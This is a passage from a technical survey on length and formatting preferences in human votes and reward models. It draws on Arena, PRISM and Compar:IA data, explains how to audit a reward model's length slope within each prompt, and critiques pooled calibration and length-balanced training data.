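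In the French Compar:IA votes, bold text is slightly more strongly associated with winning than length is. *What Wins a Vote?* reports that, with the source model and other features held fixed, one standard deviation more bold text raises the odds of winning by 11.0%, compared with 8.3% for length. The choice of variables probably explains some of the disagreement with Arena. The French analysis uses raw token differences instead of logarithms. It also includes the share of distinct words, which falls as a response gets longer and so absorbs part of length's effect.

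Controlling for the source model makes a large difference. Without that control, the figure for bold text in the French data is 29.1%, because models that use more bold also tend to win for other reasons. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Markdown formatting raised the win rate on Arena by 19 percentage points with the length gap held fixed. The paper's regression doesn't control for the source model, so this figure may be too high for the same reason.

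### Differences between prompts

Fradkin and colleagues had only one vote per prompt, so they had to group similar prompts to estimate how preferences change from one prompt to another. They did this with the three prompt scores from the previous section. The scores come from partial least squares, a method that uses the prompt's embedding to predict the winner's features minus the loser's. The researchers applied it to the thirteen features and a second readability index, and left out votes without a winner. Prompts with a high first score tend to have winning answers that are long and full of lists, bold text, tables and links.

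A big difference between winners and losers can come from a strong preference or from large differences between the responses. If the slope on length is a small $b$ and the two responses differ in length by $d$, the winner is longer than the loser by about $bd^2/2$ on average, which grows with $d$ even if the preference stays the same. The preference model avoids this problem because it uses the actual gap between the two responses in each vote. The scores only determine which prompts it treats as similar.

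Raising the second score by one standard deviation raises the win rate of the longer response from 60% to 66%, and lowering it by the same amount reduces the win rate to 53%. The table compares the variation across prompts with the variation that the model attributes to users, in log-odds. The figures for prompts combine the effects of the three scores, which are assumed to be uncorrelated.

| Feature | Average slope | Spread between prompts | Spread between users |
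|---|---|---|---|
| Length, per standard deviation | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Table present | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Emoji present | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

The prompt and the user affect length preferences about equally. Preferences for tables vary three times as much between users as between prompts, and the scores have almost no effect on the value of emoji. A reward model that sees only the prompt and response could therefore learn much more about when people want length than about when they want emoji.

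Data from PRISM confirm that the value of length depends on the request. Participants' conversations were unguided, about their values, or about controversial topics. Chen and colleagues found that length's weight was 1.68 points higher on controversial topics than in unguided conversations. It also rose by 1.38 points, a quarter of the average weight, for each standard deviation of prompt length. Both effects are clear, with standard errors of 0.41 and 0.18. The increase of 0.96 points in conversations about values is less certain because it would not remain statistically significant after a correction for the fifteen interactions in the analysis.

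None of the corresponding estimates for lists and headings differs clearly from zero, but they are too imprecise to show that formatting preferences stay the same. On controversial topics, the estimated change is −0.54 points with a standard error of 0.51. That is compatible with no change, and also with a loss of most of the average weight of 1.93.

Prompt length also varies within and between participants. A participant may favor longer responses more strongly when they write a detailed request, or participants who always write detailed requests may favor longer responses more strongly whatever they ask. The figure of 1.38 combines these two effects, much as a pooled length slope does. An analyst could separate them by letting the weight on response length also depend on each participant's average prompt length, as in Mundlak's regression.

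*What Wins a Vote?* breaks down the effects of formatting by task. The table gives the change in the odds of winning per standard deviation of each feature for seven of the nine tasks. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero.

| Task | Votes | Bold | Lists | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | +14.4%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | +3.8% | −6.1%* |
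| Code | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +2.5% | +13.1%* |
| Summarisation | 2,943 | +34.7%* | +2.0% | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −1.6% | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +12.1% | +23.2%* |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +16.3% | +4.7% | +10.3% |

Code blocks have an effect of only +0.8% over all votes, with an interval that includes zero. The breakdown by task suggests that this average combines tasks where code blocks help with tasks where they don't. Lists have a clear effect only for explanations, but explanations also have by far the most votes, so an interval that includes zero for another task doesn't show that the tasks differ. The analysis assigns prompts to tasks using keyword rules that nobody has validated on these data, and about a third of prompts fall into an "other" category. The estimates by task control for the source model but not for length, so they include some of the benefit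 of longer answers.

The influence of subject matter is less clear. The estimated effect of bold text is positive in all fourteen subjects, from +15.0% for education to +63.7% for politics and government, but the intervals for three of the smaller subjects include zero. According to the paper, readers should not infer much from the order of the subjects.

The earlier conversation is also part of the prompt, and bold text has a much smaller effect in conversations longer than one turn. With length and language held fixed, one standard deviation more bold text raises the odds of winning by 15.8% in single-turn conversations and 3.1% in longer ones. For length, the increases are 10.9% and 7.7%, and the difference is not statistically significant. Users decide whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. The analysis also adds up the formatting of all the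 replies before the vote, so if each extra bold phrase matters less than the last, the effect would shrink in longer conversations even if nobody's preferences changed.

Splitting the French votes by response length gives an even larger contrast. An extra standard deviation of length raises the odds by 44.6% when responses are short and 6.3% when they are long. As with a pair's average length, though, diminishing returns could explain this without any difference between prompts.

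Movva and colleagues predicted choices in several preference datasets from the difference between the embeddings of the two responses. Embedding the prompt together with each response did not improve the predictions. They suggest that the responses often reveal the important parts of the request. Another possible reason is that subtracting one embedding from the other removes much of what the two texts share, including the prompt. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, which may call for different formatting from the rest.

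The same study shows that preferences can conflict between datasets. Reddit users prefer informal language and jokes, while PRISM participants prefer a neutral, formal tone. The datasets differ in their prompts, annotators and how their responses were written, and any of these differences could cause the conflict.

### Differences between people

The best way to isolate differences between people is to have several of them judge the same responses. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured how well the judges' choices agreed with a language model's judgement of which response was more verbose, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.30 and 0.32 for the two sets of expert judgements and 0.37 for both non-expert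 sets. If every pair differed in verbosity, 0.30 would mean the more verbose response won 65% of the time.

Experts and non-experts differed less on structured formatting, with figures of 0.22 and 0.23 for experts and 0.25 and 0.26 for non-experts. All the groups judged the same prompts and responses, so the prompts can't explain these differences. Both experts and non-experts preferred verbose and structured responses, to slightly different degrees. But individuals can differ more than group averages do. The comparisons also don't control for other features, so some of the preference for verbosity may be a preference for more complete answers.

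The Arena estimates suggest much larger differences between individuals. According to Fradkin and colleagues, 42% of users prefer a response without a table to an otherwise identical one with a table, 46% dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter responses. The average effects of tables and emoji are small partly because users' opposite tastes cancel out.

With one vote per prompt, however, the model can't separate users' tastes from differences between prompts that the three scores don't capture. The spread between users in the earlier table could therefore be too large, and the spread between prompts too small. Arena links some votes to the same person, mostly within one sitting, but the estimation doesn't use these links. Checking this directly would require votes from the same person on many different requests over a longer period.

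This affects the paper's main conclusion, which is about choosing between models. In a simulation, the researchers took responses from ten models and selected the one that the average user should like best for each prompt. This method beat the best single model 54% of the time. When the selection also took each user's tastes into account, it won 65% of the time, and this personalization contributed 69% of the total gain in utility. The simulation assumes that tastes stay the same from prompt to prompt, and the researchers note that the 69% depends on how much of the prompt's effect their three scores capture.

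In PRISM, where people can be followed across conversations, personal information helped much less. Chen and colleagues predicted how participants would rank responses in conversations left out of training. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding what participants had written about their other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and no other source of personal information did better. A more flexible model without personal information gained 1.11 points. Each person may have had too few conversations to reveal individual tastes, but the result would also be expected if some of the apparent differences between Arena users came from their prompts.

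Movva and colleagues improved preference predictions by giving each annotator their own weights, based on only a few examples per annotator. They used Community Alignment, a dataset in which one language model wrote four deliberately different responses to each prompt. The responses differ more in topics and values than in style, so the gain is weak evidence about preferences for length or formatting.

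PRISM provides evidence that tastes for length last from one conversation to the next. Participants who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, by 0.68 points for each standard deviation in how often they asked for shorter rather than longer answers. Participants' comments about a conversation had no detectable relation to the weight they gave length in it, but this null result is weak evidence because the coding rules found only about a fifth of requests for shorter or longer answers.

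In PRISM, the slope for length varies as much between one person's conversations as it does between participants, with a spread of 0.17 in both cases. For lists and headings, the spread is 0.08 between participants and practically zero between one person's conversations. This agrees with the Arena results, where the prompt matters more for length than for most formatting. But the median PRISM response is only 57 words long, which leaves little room for headings and lists.

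Other studies describe differences between users without separating them from differences between requests. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, lets preferences vary with the prompt's embedding and reports large differences between consumers, mainly over readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. But the embedding could reflect what people are asking for as well as who is asking. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) finds that individual Arena users' rankings of models differ from the overall ranking. Someone who mostly asks for code may rank models differently from someone who mostly asks for stories, even if they would agree about every response.

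### Does the preference ever reverse?

None of these studies identifies a type of prompt for which people reliably prefer the shorter response. In PRISM, response length has a positive weight in all three types of conversation. If that weight changes linearly with prompt length, it would reach zero only for prompts more than three standard deviations shorter than average.

The Arena model implies that the preference for longer responses reverses on some prompts. The slope on length falls to zero for prompts 1.5 standard deviations below average on the second score and is negative below that. If the three scores are uncorrelated and normally distributed, about one prompt in ten has a negative slope. But the model assumes the slope changes linearly with each score, so it must eventually cross zero. To confirm the reversal, the researchers would have to look separately at votes on the prompts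 with the lowest scores.

The random slopes in PRISM support the same conclusion. The average slope is 0.23, with a spread of 0.17 between conversations. If slopes follow a normal distribution, the slope would be negative in about 9% of an average participant's conversations. These conversations can't be identified from the model, and some of the spread may come from changes in the participant's judgement.

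Among formatting features, code blocks in the French data are the best candidate for a preference that reverses between tasks, with estimates of +13.1% for coding requests and −6.1% for writing. A reversal is plausible because code blocks are the normal way to present a program but have no obvious use in a letter. However, the writing estimate is the only one of 45 across tasks and features whose interval lies entirely below zero, and chance alone would produce about one such interval even if formatting had no effect. The negative estimate for bold text in translations is even less certain, as its interval includes zero.

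People may still prefer short answers to simple questions, but these datasets are poorly suited to testing this. A limit on output length cut off 12.9% of PRISM responses mid-sentence, and few were long enough to annoy readers. At least 24% of participants asked for more detail at some point, compared with 7% who asked for something shorter. On Arena, 38% of the prompts that Fradkin and colleagues classified by topic were requests for information, but their preference model uses the three scores instead of the topics, so it does not estimate a separate length slope for these requests. The slope of −0.5 for factual questions in the earlier example therefore remains hypothetical.

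## Checking a trained reward model within prompts

A trained reward model can score hundreds of responses to the same prompt, which would be impractical for a human annotator, so a developer can measure how much the model's score changes with response length for each prompt separately.

### The audit in order

The developer starts with prompts like those the reward model will be used on, and samples many responses to each from the language model whose outputs the reward model will rank. The choice of language model matters because a length slope depends on the responses as well as on the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* defines reliance on a feature as a joint property of the reward model, the features and the distribution of responses. Sampling from a single language model also prevents quality differences between source models from affecting the slope. Reinforcement learning changes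 the language model, so the developer needs fresh samples as training proceeds.

The reward model then scores every response, and the developer computes a slope or a correlation between length and score for each prompt. A slope is in points per word, the unit needed for a comparison with human preferences. A correlation has no units, so it can be compared across reward models whose scores are on different scales. Prompt offsets affect neither. Rank correlations are also useful, because a single response that repeats itself until it hits the length limit can dominate an ordinary correlation.

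Next, the developer averages the correlations over prompts. A plain average gives every prompt the same weight, whereas $\beta_W$ gives more weight to prompts whose response lengths vary more. In the earlier example, the essays got 96% of that weight. The plain average is usually better for an audit because a request for a capital city then counts as much as a request for an essay.

The average correlation can be near zero even when the effects are large. If the correlation is +0.3 for half the prompts and −0.3 for the other half, the average is zero, but the reward model distorts its choice on every prompt. The developer therefore also examines the spread of the correlations, then repeats the calculation for each type of prompt, classifying prompts by their text alone. The developer then compares the slopes for each type with the slopes of human preferences, because a reward model should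 not have a zero slope where people want detail.

### Removing noise from the spread

Some of the spread comes from having a limited number of responses. If length and score are unrelated for a prompt, the correlation in a sample of $m$ responses still varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m-1}$. With 64 responses, that is 0.126. The variance of the measured correlations is the variance of the true ones plus this noise, so if the measured correlations have standard deviation $s$, the true spread is about

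$$\tau = \sqrt{s^2 - \frac{1}{m-1}}$$

An observed spread of 0.20 implies a true spread of $\sqrt{0.0400 - 0.0159} = 0.155$. If the average correlation were 0.134 and the true correlations followed a normal distribution, about 19% of prompts would have a negative correlation. Without the noise correction, the estimate would be 25%.

The formula slightly overstates the noise when the true correlations are far from zero. A developer can avoid the formula by randomly splitting each prompt's 64 responses into two halves and computing the correlation in each half. The two halves have independent noise, so the covariance between their correlations across prompts estimates $\tau^2$ directly.

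The average is much more precise than the correlation for any single prompt. With 512 prompts and an observed spread of 0.20, the average has a standard error of 0.009. Scoring eight responses to each of 4,096 prompts would require the same total number of responses and reduce the standard error to about 0.006. But the noise variance would be six times the true variance, so a small mistake in the noise correction would badly distort the estimated spread. One prompt with 64 responses has a margin of error of about 0.25, which is too large to reliably identify individual prompts with a modest length bias.

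### What a correlation does to selection

A correlation of 0.134 sounds negligible, but best-of-n selection picks from the extreme of the score distribution. If length and score are jointly normal among the responses to a prompt, the selected response is longer than average by

$$\rho \times e_n$$

standard deviations of length, where $\rho$ is the within-prompt correlation and $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. This maximum is 1.03 for four responses, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. With a correlation of 0.134, best-of-4 picks responses 0.14 standard deviations longer than average, and best-of-64 picks responses 0.31 standard deviations longer. If the lengths for a prompt have a standard deviation of 100 words, the second figure is 31 words.

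The approximation fails if the relation between length and score changes among the highest-scoring responses. A developer who already has the scores can check this by subtracting the average length of all 64 responses to each prompt from the length of the selected one, then averaging the differences over prompts.

### Comparing with human slopes

Published human slopes, such as those from Arena and PRISM, come from other prompts and other language models' responses. A closer comparison needs human votes on some of the sampled responses. The developer can then predict each vote from the gap in reward and the gap in length, separately for each type of prompt $g$:

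$$P(j \text{ beats } k \mid i) = \sigma\big(\kappa_g (r_{ij}-r_{ik}) + \delta_g (x_{ij}-x_{ik})\big)$$

If the reward model weights length as people do, the length gap adds nothing to the prediction and $\delta_g$ is zero. A negative $\delta_g$ means that the model gives length too much weight for that type of prompt. In an earlier example, the slope on essay requests was 0.2 per hundred words for people and 0.6 for the model. If the model otherwise predicts the votes well, $\kappa_g$ is 1 and $\delta_g$ is −0.4.

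The coefficient $\kappa_g$ also corrects for overconfidence. If the model's score gaps are twice as wide as the votes justify, $\kappa_g$ is 0.5. The model's slope of 0.6 is then scaled to 0.3, and $\delta_g$ is −0.1. The regression can't separate a reward for length itself from a failure to account for something else that goes with length, such as padding, because both make the model score longer responses wrongly.

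The number of votes needed depends heavily on the difference in length between the paired responses. With pairs that differ by 150 words, roughly 200 votes give a standard error of 0.1 per hundred words. With pairs that differ by 20 words, the same precision takes about 10,000 votes. The developer should therefore choose pairs with large length gaps from the 64 responses. Short factual questions may have few such pairs, and existing studies provide the least evidence about human preferences on these prompts.

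### A calibration based on a pooled curve

Whether a check is pooled or within-prompt matters most when a developer uses it to judge a correction. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, propose a length correction that needs no retraining. They assume each score is the sum of an underlying reward and a bias that depends only on the response's length. They estimate the bias by fitting one smooth curve of score against length to all scored responses, regardless of prompt, and then subtract the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score.

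The curve comes from LOWESS, a form of locally weighted regression. At each length, LOWESS selects a fixed share of all responses, those closest in length, and fits a straight line to them, giving more weight to the closest. It then refits the line several times, giving less weight to responses whose scores lie far from the curve. This takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on a single processor.

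Huang and colleagues tested the calibration on 33 reward models with RewardBench, which has two responses per prompt. The average absolute rank correlation between length and score fell from 0.293 to 0.023, and they concluded that the method had removed the models' preference for length. But this correlation pools 5,970 responses across prompts, so it could also be near zero if a model's within-prompt and across-prompt slopes offset each other after calibration.

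### The same calibration checked within prompts

*One Bias After Another*, presented at ICML 2026, checks the calibration both ways. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model. They fitted the calibration curve on 293 prompts and tested it on the other 512. They did this for five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one based on DeBERTa.

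The calibration reduced the mean absolute pooled correlation between length and reward over the five models from 0.316 to 0.037, but the mean absolute within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the average within-prompt correlation for each model. Its last column shows how often a judge preferred the calibrated model's selected response to the original model's, after AlpacaEval's length control.

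| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

The mean absolute correlation rose only slightly, but all five correlations moved downwards, and their signed average went from +0.079 to −0.096. The calibration turned a mild preference for longer responses into a similarly mild preference for shorter ones. By the normal approximation, best-of-64 with Skywork-Qwen-0.6B went from picking responses 0.2 standard deviations longer than average to picking responses 0.5 standard deviations shorter. These changes are far too large to be sampling noise with 512 prompts.

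The researchers averaged over prompts before taking absolute values, so effects of opposite sign on different prompts cancel in every figure in the table. The paper doesn't report the spread between prompts or a breakdown by prompt type. The correlation on a typical prompt could be much stronger than 0.1 in either direction.

The win rates average 49.7%, and individual win rates don't closely follow the length correlations. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest length correlation and the best win rate. This may be partly because zero correlation is the wrong target. If the judge prefers brevity on some prompts, a model that penalises length will sometimes do better on them. The audit measures how much length influences selection, but showing whether that influence is harmful requires a comparison with human or expert judgements.

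Correct answers provide a more objective standard on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers fitted the calibration on 512 questions and tested it on 807 others, again with 64 responses per question.

| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | +0.015 | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.030 | +0.146 | 71.5% | 67.9% |
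| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.022 | +0.112 | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | +0.134 | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | +0.074 | 65.8% | 66.2% |

The calibration raised the mean absolute correlation across the five models from 0.076 to 0.096. This average understates the increase in most of the models because it includes DeBERTa, which had a strong length preference that the calibration nearly removed. For the other four models, the mean rose from 0.02 to 0.12. Their scores had barely depended on the length of a solution before the calibration, but afterwards they tended to be higher for longer solutions.

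Average best-of-64 accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. AllenAI's model accounts for more than four fifths of the fall, with 29 fewer correct answers out of 807. The other changes were five questions or fewer and could easily be chance. The evidence that the calibration harmed accuracy is therefore weaker than the evidence that it changed the length preference. In the same tests, the paper's own correction, which is based on the reward model's internal activations, reduced the mean absolute within-prompt correlation to 0.035 on AlpacaEval and 0.007 on GSM8K.

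### Why a pooled curve gives the wrong correction

Suppose the reward model's score for response $j$ to prompt $i$ is

$$r_{ij} = a_i + b\,x_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the prompt's baseline score and $b$ is the within-prompt length slope. Let $A(x)$ be the average baseline of the prompts that supply responses of length $x$, weighted by how many they supply. If the remaining variation $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is unrelated to length, the fitted curve estimates $A(x) + bx$. Subtracting the curve from each score leaves

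$$a_i - A(x_{ij}) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The calibration removes the length slope $b$, as intended, but adds $-A(x_{ij})$ to the score, a term that varies among the responses to a single prompt. If prompts with longer responses have higher baselines, $A$ rises with length and the calibrated model penalises longer responses; if they have lower baselines, it rewards them. The calibration works as intended only when the baselines are unrelated to length. This is the nonlinear version of the earlier result that subtracting a pooled slope leaves a within-prompt slope of $-w(\beta_A-\beta_W)$.

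To justify their method, Huang and colleagues assume that in a dataset of response pairs, the expected difference in underlying reward is zero whatever the two lengths are. This assumption is about responses to the same prompt, but their estimator compares the average score of all responses of one length with the average score of all responses of another, and those averages come from different mixes of prompts. The assumption doesn't rule out different baselines across prompts. It also implies that people have no average preference for length, which conflicts with the votes on Arena.

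The signs in both tables fit this explanation. On AlpacaEval, the within-prompt correlations fell for every model, as they would if the pooled curve rose with length. Robinson's formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts. The within-prompt part of a pooled correlation can't be larger than the within-prompt correlation, so at most about 0.10 of the 0.316 came from within prompts and at least two thirds came from across prompts. The consequences are clearest for AllenAI's model, which already scored longer responses slightly lower within prompts, and the calibration made this worse. Scaling down the subtracted curve would reduce the damage for this model but could never bring its correlation closer to zero than it was before calibration.

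On GSM8K the correlations rose for every model except DeBERTa, which suggests that the pooled curves fell with length. Problem difficulty would explain this, because solutions to hard problems tend to be long and are often wrong, so a good reward model gives them lower average scores. The falling curve then looks like a penalty on length, so the calibration adds points to the longer solutions to each problem. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report the curves or the pooled correlations for GSM8K.

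Baselines also contain prompt offsets, which Bradley-Terry training does not determine. If two reward models rank responses identically within each prompt but have different offsets, a pooled curve would correct them differently, and their rankings would no longer agree. This matters in practice because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found large offsets in real reward models.

The calibration has nevertheless helped in other experiments that select within prompts. On RewardBench, combining it with a fixed length penalty raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across the 33 models. Huang and colleagues used calibrated scores to choose the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained language models on those pairs. This raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for one language model and 7 for another, compared with training on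 pairs chosen using the original scores.

Differences between the reward models could explain why the two sets of results differ. A fixed penalty per character, which prompt offsets can't distort, also improved most of the models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2024. Those models probably had a strong within-prompt preference for length, so a correction in roughly the right direction helped even if its size was wrong. AllenAI and Skywork trained the newer models on data curated to prevent such a preference. When there is little within-prompt bias to remove, most of what a pooled curve subtracts is error. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, is the only one whose within-prompt correlation moved closer to zero on both sets of prompts.

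The responses differ too. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted the curve to responses from 184 language models to the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts. With so many models, response lengths vary widely for each prompt, which increases the within-prompt share of the variation and brings the pooled slope closer to the within-prompt slope. Samples from a single small model probably vary less in length. Neither paper reports the within-prompt share, but anyone with the response lengths could compute it.

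Huang and colleagues used a safer version when they calibrated GPT-4 as a pairwise judge. They fitted the curve to the difference in score as a function of the difference in length, so baselines cancel in both the fit and the correction.

### Lengths outside the sample

An audit of sampled responses covers only the lengths that the language model already produces. *One Bias After Another* also includes a test with a much wider range of lengths. For each GSM8K question, the researchers took a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. They had a language model rewrite the correct solution to be more verbose, raising its average to 477 words, and checked whether the reward models still ranked it above the incorrect one.

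AllenAI's model preferred the original correct solution in 81.2% of cases, but the verbose one in only 56.2%. The rate fell by 7 to 14 points for the three Skywork models and rose from 49.5% to 83.7% for DeBERTa. Yet among sampled GSM8K solutions, the AllenAI and Skywork models had correlations within 0.03 of zero, so all four would have passed an audit that used only those samples.

Both results can be true of the same model. The best-of-n samples from the small language model rarely include a solution padded to almost three times its length, and length has little effect within the range they cover. Reinforcement learning could train the language model to write solutions of lengths where the effect is strong. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes or awkward prose that the reward models correctly penalised, so length may not explain the whole drop.

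The AllenAI model also shows that a pooled correlation can mislead about the direction of a length preference. On RewardBench 2, its pooled rank correlation between length and reward was +0.369, which would suggest that it clearly prefers long responses. Within AlpacaEval prompts, the correlation was −0.061, and the rewriting test points to a penalty on verbosity. The three tests use different prompts and responses, so differences between the datasets may explain part of the contrast.

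### Centred reliance

*Reward Bias Substitution*, from May 2026, reports the same best-of-64 experiment as *One Bias After Another*, with the same figures. The papers share three authors, so their agreement is not an independent replication. The later description specifies that the calibration used a third of the data for each local fit and three rounds of refitting, with no tuning for individual reward models. After calibration, two of the five models had worse win rates, two had better ones, and one showed no clear change. *Reward Bias Substitution* interprets these results more cautiously, because the length-controlled win rate can itself respond to changes in length. The two losses therefore need support from the within-prompt correlations.

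The paper argues more broadly that developers must test a correction on responses from an optimised language model, and it supports this with a theorem and a training run. For length specifically, it warns against reporting only pooled correlations when the reward model will choose among responses to the same prompt.

The paper also defines a measure suited to that purpose. Its basic measure, linear reliance, is the set of coefficients from a regression of reward on several features over all responses. Centred reliance uses the same regression after subtracting each prompt's averages from the reward and from every feature:

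$$g_{\text{cent}} = \big(E[\bar\Phi\bar\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1} E[\bar\Phi\,\bar R]$$

Here $\bar\Phi$ is the list of feature values and $\bar R$ is the reward, each with its average for the prompt subtracted, and $E$ is an average over all prompts and responses. With length as the only feature, the formula reduces to $\beta_W$. With several features, it gives the fixed-effects coefficients, so the coefficient for length measures its effect with formatting held constant.

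A prompt offset can change basic reliance but not centred reliance, because the subtraction removes it. In the six-response example, with length as the only feature, basic reliance is +0.0125 per word and centred reliance is −0.010. Subtracting 4 from both scores for prompt B and 8 from both scores for prompt C lowers basic reliance to +0.0026 and leaves centred reliance at −0.010.

Computing both basic and centred reliance helps show whether an effect lies between prompts or within them. If basic reliance on a feature is large and centred reliance is small, the association lies mostly between prompts and has little influence on selection. The method can't estimate a coefficient for a feature that never varies within a prompt, such as the prompt's own length. When features are almost perfectly correlated, the paper recommends ridge regression, which shrinks unstable coefficients.

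Like $\beta_W$, centred reliance averages slopes across prompts, so opposite slopes can cancel, and prompts with more varied responses get more weight. The best-of-64 experiment instead averages within-prompt correlations, which weights prompts equally but doesn't control for other features. A thorough audit would compute centred reliance separately for each type of prompt and report how much the correlations vary across prompts.

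### Long responses in PiKa

Dataset descriptions often give only an average length. Responses in the supervised training data in *PIKA* average 5,305 characters, or around 1,300 tokens, substantially longer than in existing datasets. Each response is the one that the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B scored highest among several candidates. The average alone doesn't show whether the dataset is long because the reward model favored longer candidates.

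The average length of PiKa's selected responses doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model's selection, because the prompts call for long answers whichever candidate it selects. They are requests for expert knowledge, with an average difficulty of 7.39 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.65 for the Magpie-Pro dataset. Isolating the effect of selection requires comparing the selected response with the other candidates for the same prompt.

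The effect of selection could be small. Suppose each prompt had five candidates whose lengths had a standard deviation of 20% of the prompt's average. Suppose also that length and score had a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, more than twice this reward model's correlation on AlpacaEval. Under the normal approximation, choosing the highest-scoring candidate would add about 7% to the average length, or roughly 350 of the 5,305 characters. The prompts and the language model that wrote the responses would account for the rest.

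On responses from a much smaller language model, the same reward model had average within-prompt correlations of 0.134 on AlpacaEval and 0.022 on GSM8K. A developer who audited it only on mathematics would have found almost no length preference and could have been surprised by its choices on more open-ended requests.

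## Correcting reward models prompt by prompt

The simplest way to correct a reward model's length slope is to subtract a fixed number of points $c$ per hundred words from every score. This changes the model's slope for prompt $i$ from $b_i$ to $b_i - c$. Because $c$ is the same for every prompt, the penalty works only if the model makes the same error on every kind of prompt.

A single penalty can correct a reward model whose slope is off by the same amount on every prompt. In an earlier example, the model's slope was 0.4 too high for both essay requests and capital-city questions, so $c = 0.4$ would correct both. But no single penalty can correct the model that learned a slope of 0.83 for all prompts when people's slopes were +1 for essays and −0.5 for factual questions. Its errors are −0.17 and +1.33, and a penalty shifts both by the same amount, so they stay 1.5 apart.

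| Points subtracted per hundred words | Error on essay requests | Error on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | +1.33 |
| 0.58 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| 0.83 | −1.00 | +0.50 |
| 1.33 | −1.50 | 0 |

A developer who thinks length should never matter would choose 0.83, which makes both of the model's slopes zero. This helps with factual questions but makes the error on essays six times as large. Correcting the model on both requires an adjustment that depends on the prompt.

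### Training pairs

Balancing the training data by length has the same limitation. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) followed Singhal and colleagues in balancing WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to questions, so that longer and shorter responses won equally often at every length difference. A reward model trained on the balanced data agreed with people on 59.1% of test pairs, compared with 62.2% for one trained on the original data. A language model trained with scores from the balanced-data reward model wrote responses 37% shorter than it had before.

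One reason is that balancing over all prompts acts like a global penalty. Suppose essays and factual answers both come in pairs that differ by 200 words. With the human slopes above, the longer response wins 88% of essay pairs and 27% of factual pairs, or 57% overall. Dropping a random 26% of the pairs that the longer response won brings the overall figure to 50%. This multiplies the odds that the longer response wins by 0.74 for every prompt, so both slopes fall by 0.15, to +0.85 and −0.65. Both slopes were correct in the original votes, so balancing makes them wrong. Balancing separately within each type would bring both slopes to zero, which is correct only if people don't care about length.

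It is better to keep the votes as they are and collect more informative pairs. A developer can have one language model write a short, a medium and a long response to every prompt, and ask people to rank the three. In the earlier example, factual answers differed in length by only 50 words, and about 260 pairs were needed to put their slope two standard errors from zero. With a difference of 200 words, about 20 pairs are enough.

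Wider gaps also increase the benefit of learning separate slopes. A single slope achieved 82% of the possible reduction in loss when factual answers differed by 50 words, but it achieves only 5% when they differ by 200 words, as essays do. The remaining 95% requires separate slopes for the two types.

Reweighting existing pairs requires no new data but is less effective. Counting each factual pair eight times in the original example would lower the best single slope from 0.83 to about 0.35, which is still wrong for both types. The extra weight helps if the network can learn separate slopes, but it also magnifies the noise in the factual votes.

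### Counterfactual pairs

Even when responses vary in length, the longer ones usually contain more information, so votes on them don't show whether people prefer the information or the length. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, separate the two by rewriting responses. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer and had GPT-4o-mini produce two kinds of rewrite. One keeps the meaning and changes the length, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. The other changes the meaning and keeps the length about the same, for example by removing details or substituting other information.

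The researchers first used the rewrites to find pairs where length decided which response scored higher. They scored each pair with a reference reward model, then replaced one response with a longer or shorter version of itself and scored the pair again. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of these replacements reversed the model's choice, which happened in 47% of pairs.

Suppose response A beat response B in such a pair mainly because A was longer. The training data then include a pair in which B is labelled the winner over a version of A cut to B's length. They also include a pair in which A is labelled the winner over a version of A with the same length but worse content. This gave about 412,000 training pairs.

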